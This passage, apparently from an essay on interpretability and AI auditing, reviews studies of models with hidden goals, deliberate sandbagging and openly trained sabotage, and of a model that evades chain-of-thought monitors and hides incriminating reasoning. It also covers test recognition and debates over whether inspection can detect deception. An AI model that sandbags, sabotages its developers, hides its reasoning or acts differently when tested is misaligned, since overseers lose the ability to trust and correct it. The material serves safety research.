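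These results count against the idea that inspection is the best way to find a hidden fault, but less strongly than the table suggests. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the features. In a discussion of Nanda's views, one commenter also pointed out that companies put far more effort into how a product talks than researchers put into how a test model talks. A commercial model may therefore have learned to say reassuring things much more thoroughly, in which case its internals would be a better guide to its faults than what it says. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in a model, so faults that emerge in ordinary training may be harder to find.

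The detection rates also show how little a clean audit proves. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a hidden fault, and that the audit finds such a fault with probability $d$ and never accuses a clean model. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

With $p=10\%$ and the best tool's detection rate of 58%, the probability falls to about 4.5%. With the 22% that the agent averaged on the hardest group of models, it falls only to 8%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a detection rate of about 99%. This calculation overstates how much the audit helps, because it ignores false alarms and assumes that someone can tell which of the ten guesses is right.

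### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

False alarms were a serious problem when the UK AI Security Institute ran its own game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming.

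In the first phase the auditors had 160 hours of working time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every model honest. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging.

The probes did better than the methods that looked only at behaviour. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also gave false alarms on honest models, and the auditors had no good way to decide how far to trust the probes. Anyone who uses a probe on a real model will have the same difficulty, because there are no known answers to calibrate it against.

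In the second phase the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on one correct example of how to answer a test question restored every sandbagging model's full ability. The auditors still classified only two models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved honest models. Developers could therefore remove sandbagging without knowing whether a model had it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend doing so for now. They caution that the training might work less well on a model with its own reasons for underperforming. They also trained the sandbagging into the models directly, which may have made it harder to detect than a fault that arises by accident. Two sandbagging models are too few to give a detection rate.

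Auditors do much better when the model does not conceal its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to conceal it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who had two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence about the saboteurs.

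The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three. Individual conversations contained plenty of evidence of the other two, but averaging the scores hid it. If 1% of conversations contain obvious sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for bad behaviour, while the rest average 3, the overall average is still only 3.06. The reviewer succeeded because he read the worst conversations himself. In one, a model had written in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic.

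This audit relied on what the models did and wrote, so its success is little evidence about whether anyone can read their activations. But it gives some reason to think Anthropic would notice if one of its current models were openly working against the company.

### Inspection before release

By 2026 Anthropic was inspecting models' internals when deciding whether to release them, and reporting some of the results in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Olah had hoped for roughly this in 2019, when his team was developing model diffing, a technique for comparing two models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a section on model diffing.

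The same card describes a new way to combine inspection with testing. Running more tests does not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with that recognition and repeated its behavioural tests. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who reviews system cards in his newsletter, quoted the result in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Some bad behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and most other results barely changed.

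Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its ordinary test results suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same in real life, and the ordinary results would be accurate. Mowshowitz thought it should not be very difficult to find out which explanation is right. Until someone does, the experiment shows that the internal change affected behaviour, but not which set of results reflects how the model behaves in real life.

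Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview in tools that act on their own, it put the model through a new kind of check. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's April 2026 card, reports that specialists in alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours and ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only after staff had begun to use the model under monitoring. The check tested whether inspectors could find faults that nobody had planted, though one day is a short time for such a search.

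Inspection has been more useful for interpreting behaviour already observed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Someone reading only the transcript might not be able to tell such actions from honest mistakes. Christiano wanted an overseer to have this kind of information, although here people learned it after the model had acted. The card also acknowledged that the model did not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

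Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was "very unlikely". It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic had trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment of them. From any one of these alone, it concluded only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

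Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail together, and these might. If models can hide a goal from the current assessment, earlier models may have done so too, which would make the reassuring experience with them weaker evidence. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another of the company's cards, adds that the evaluators mostly come from the same family of models as the one they evaluate, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

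Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Earlier that month, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had explained that its assessment reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company's confidence changed because of what models had done, not because of anything it had found inside them. In November, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for a newer model, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but said that such borderline ratings were ultimately "a function of vibes".

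### Reading what the model writes

Many recent models work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In 2019 hardly anyone in the dispute considered that a capable network might produce a readable record of its own reasoning. For a while, researchers could learn from this record much of what they had expected to learn through interpretability.

A language model's written reasoning is useful to inspect because the model uses it to calculate. In the usual design, a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do more on a hard problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Nanda argued that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to put important information in these notes. A plan to sabotage a large piece of software, for example, may be too complicated to work out without them. The notes are also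 easy to check, since another language model can read them and nobody has to interpret an activation.

The weakness is that the notes may be incomplete. Claude had already written out steps that did not match how it reached its answer, and a model may need no notes for a short thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026).

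On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, and said that its reasoning was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the system card, as The Stack reported in *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* (2026).

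OpenAI measured this by how much of the model's misbehaviour a reader could detect from its reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post that quotes the system card, explains that some of the tests gave the model a reason to avoid detection and others did not. When it had such a reason, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI stressed that its evidence for evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that it had found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

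OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But the number of flags depends on two things:

$$\text{flags}=\text{cases of misbehaviour}\times\text{chance of noticing each one}.$$

If the second number halves, so does the number of flags, even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. A deleted file is visible whatever the model writes, so the improvement may well be real. The comparison is weaker for misbehaviour that people recognise mainly from the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concluded that the results made it more important to develop auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, which leads researchers back to studying the weights and activations.

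Some of the alarm was about models that might follow Astra. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more calculation without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until no readable steps were left, though they did not think it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to help create an industry-wide standard.

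Christiano raised much the same worry about MIRI's transparent designs, that a readable system has to compete with unreadable ones. MIRI had to invent a readable system first, but developers already have a readable chain of thought and could lose it by choosing a more efficient design.

### What people in the dispute think now

Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic with Olah and others, has made the most prominent case for inspection since Olah's. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argued that a model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it deceives people, just as you can't reliably identify a terrorist by asking them whether they are one. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan that would have a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. Developers would treat the model and scan it again, as a doctor does with a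 patient.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. He also thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability would be ready several years too late, which is why he called it a race. Anthropic set itself the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei asked governments to restrict exports of advanced chips to China to allow more time for the work. He acknowledged that the roughly 30 million features Anthropic had found in one model were probably a small fraction of the total.

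The goal is also easier than it may sound, because a tool that detects most problems could still miss the one that matters. A model with a hidden goal would be among the hardest cases. Retraining a model to fix what a scan finds, then scanning it again, carries the risk Christiano described in 2018, that retraining removes the faults the scan can see and leaves the others.

A few weeks later Nanda replied to this line of argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that inspection was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can say anything, whereas faking its internal thoughts seems much harder. He now thought this reasoning held interpretability to a looser standard than tests of behaviour. Existing tools have errors that nobody can explain, features overlap, and an inspector who finds no deception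 cannot know that there is none. These problems remain even if the model does not try to disguise its thoughts.

One commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round this by running only the part they understood and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. This resembles Goh's idea of a faithful translation. Others answered that no existing explanation came close. One estimated that the best explanations accounted for 20 to 50% of the small parts they tried to explain. Another doubted that "understood" was a strict enough standard, because a reconstruction can carry unnoticed information in the exact strength of its features.

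Nanda did not want to abandon the field. He had worked for Olah at Anthropic, and Olah's results on images had inspired him. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He compared a guarantee that a model is not deceptive to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. He wanted a collection of imperfect checks that fail in different ways, including probes that need little compute and run whenever people use a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would work on tasks where it could measure whether its methods helped.

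With this, Nanda gives up Olah's 2019 hope that people might turn a whole network into readable code. He also concedes a good deal to MIRI, whose researchers never thought looking inside a network would give them the confidence they wanted. But his reasons are partly new, because he draws on years of attempts to read language models, whereas Soares argued in 2018 mainly from an analogy with evolution.

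Yudkowsky and Soares restated the pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, and argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They see the way these systems are made as a reason not to build them, and call for an international halt. Amodei agrees that the systems are "grown more than they are built", a remark he credits to Olah, but concludes that they should be studied as one might study a plant.

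Nanda is not confident that a superintelligence could be made safe either. He saw three choices: not to build one, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want; to have less capable AI systems do research and find better methods first; or to go ahead without fully reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". The second choice is close to Christiano's old plan of using weaker systems to oversee stronger ones, and it requires people to trust the weaker systems before the better methods exist. Nanda thought current kinds of inspection could help people decide whether to trust them, because these early systems should be much easier to check than a superintelligence.
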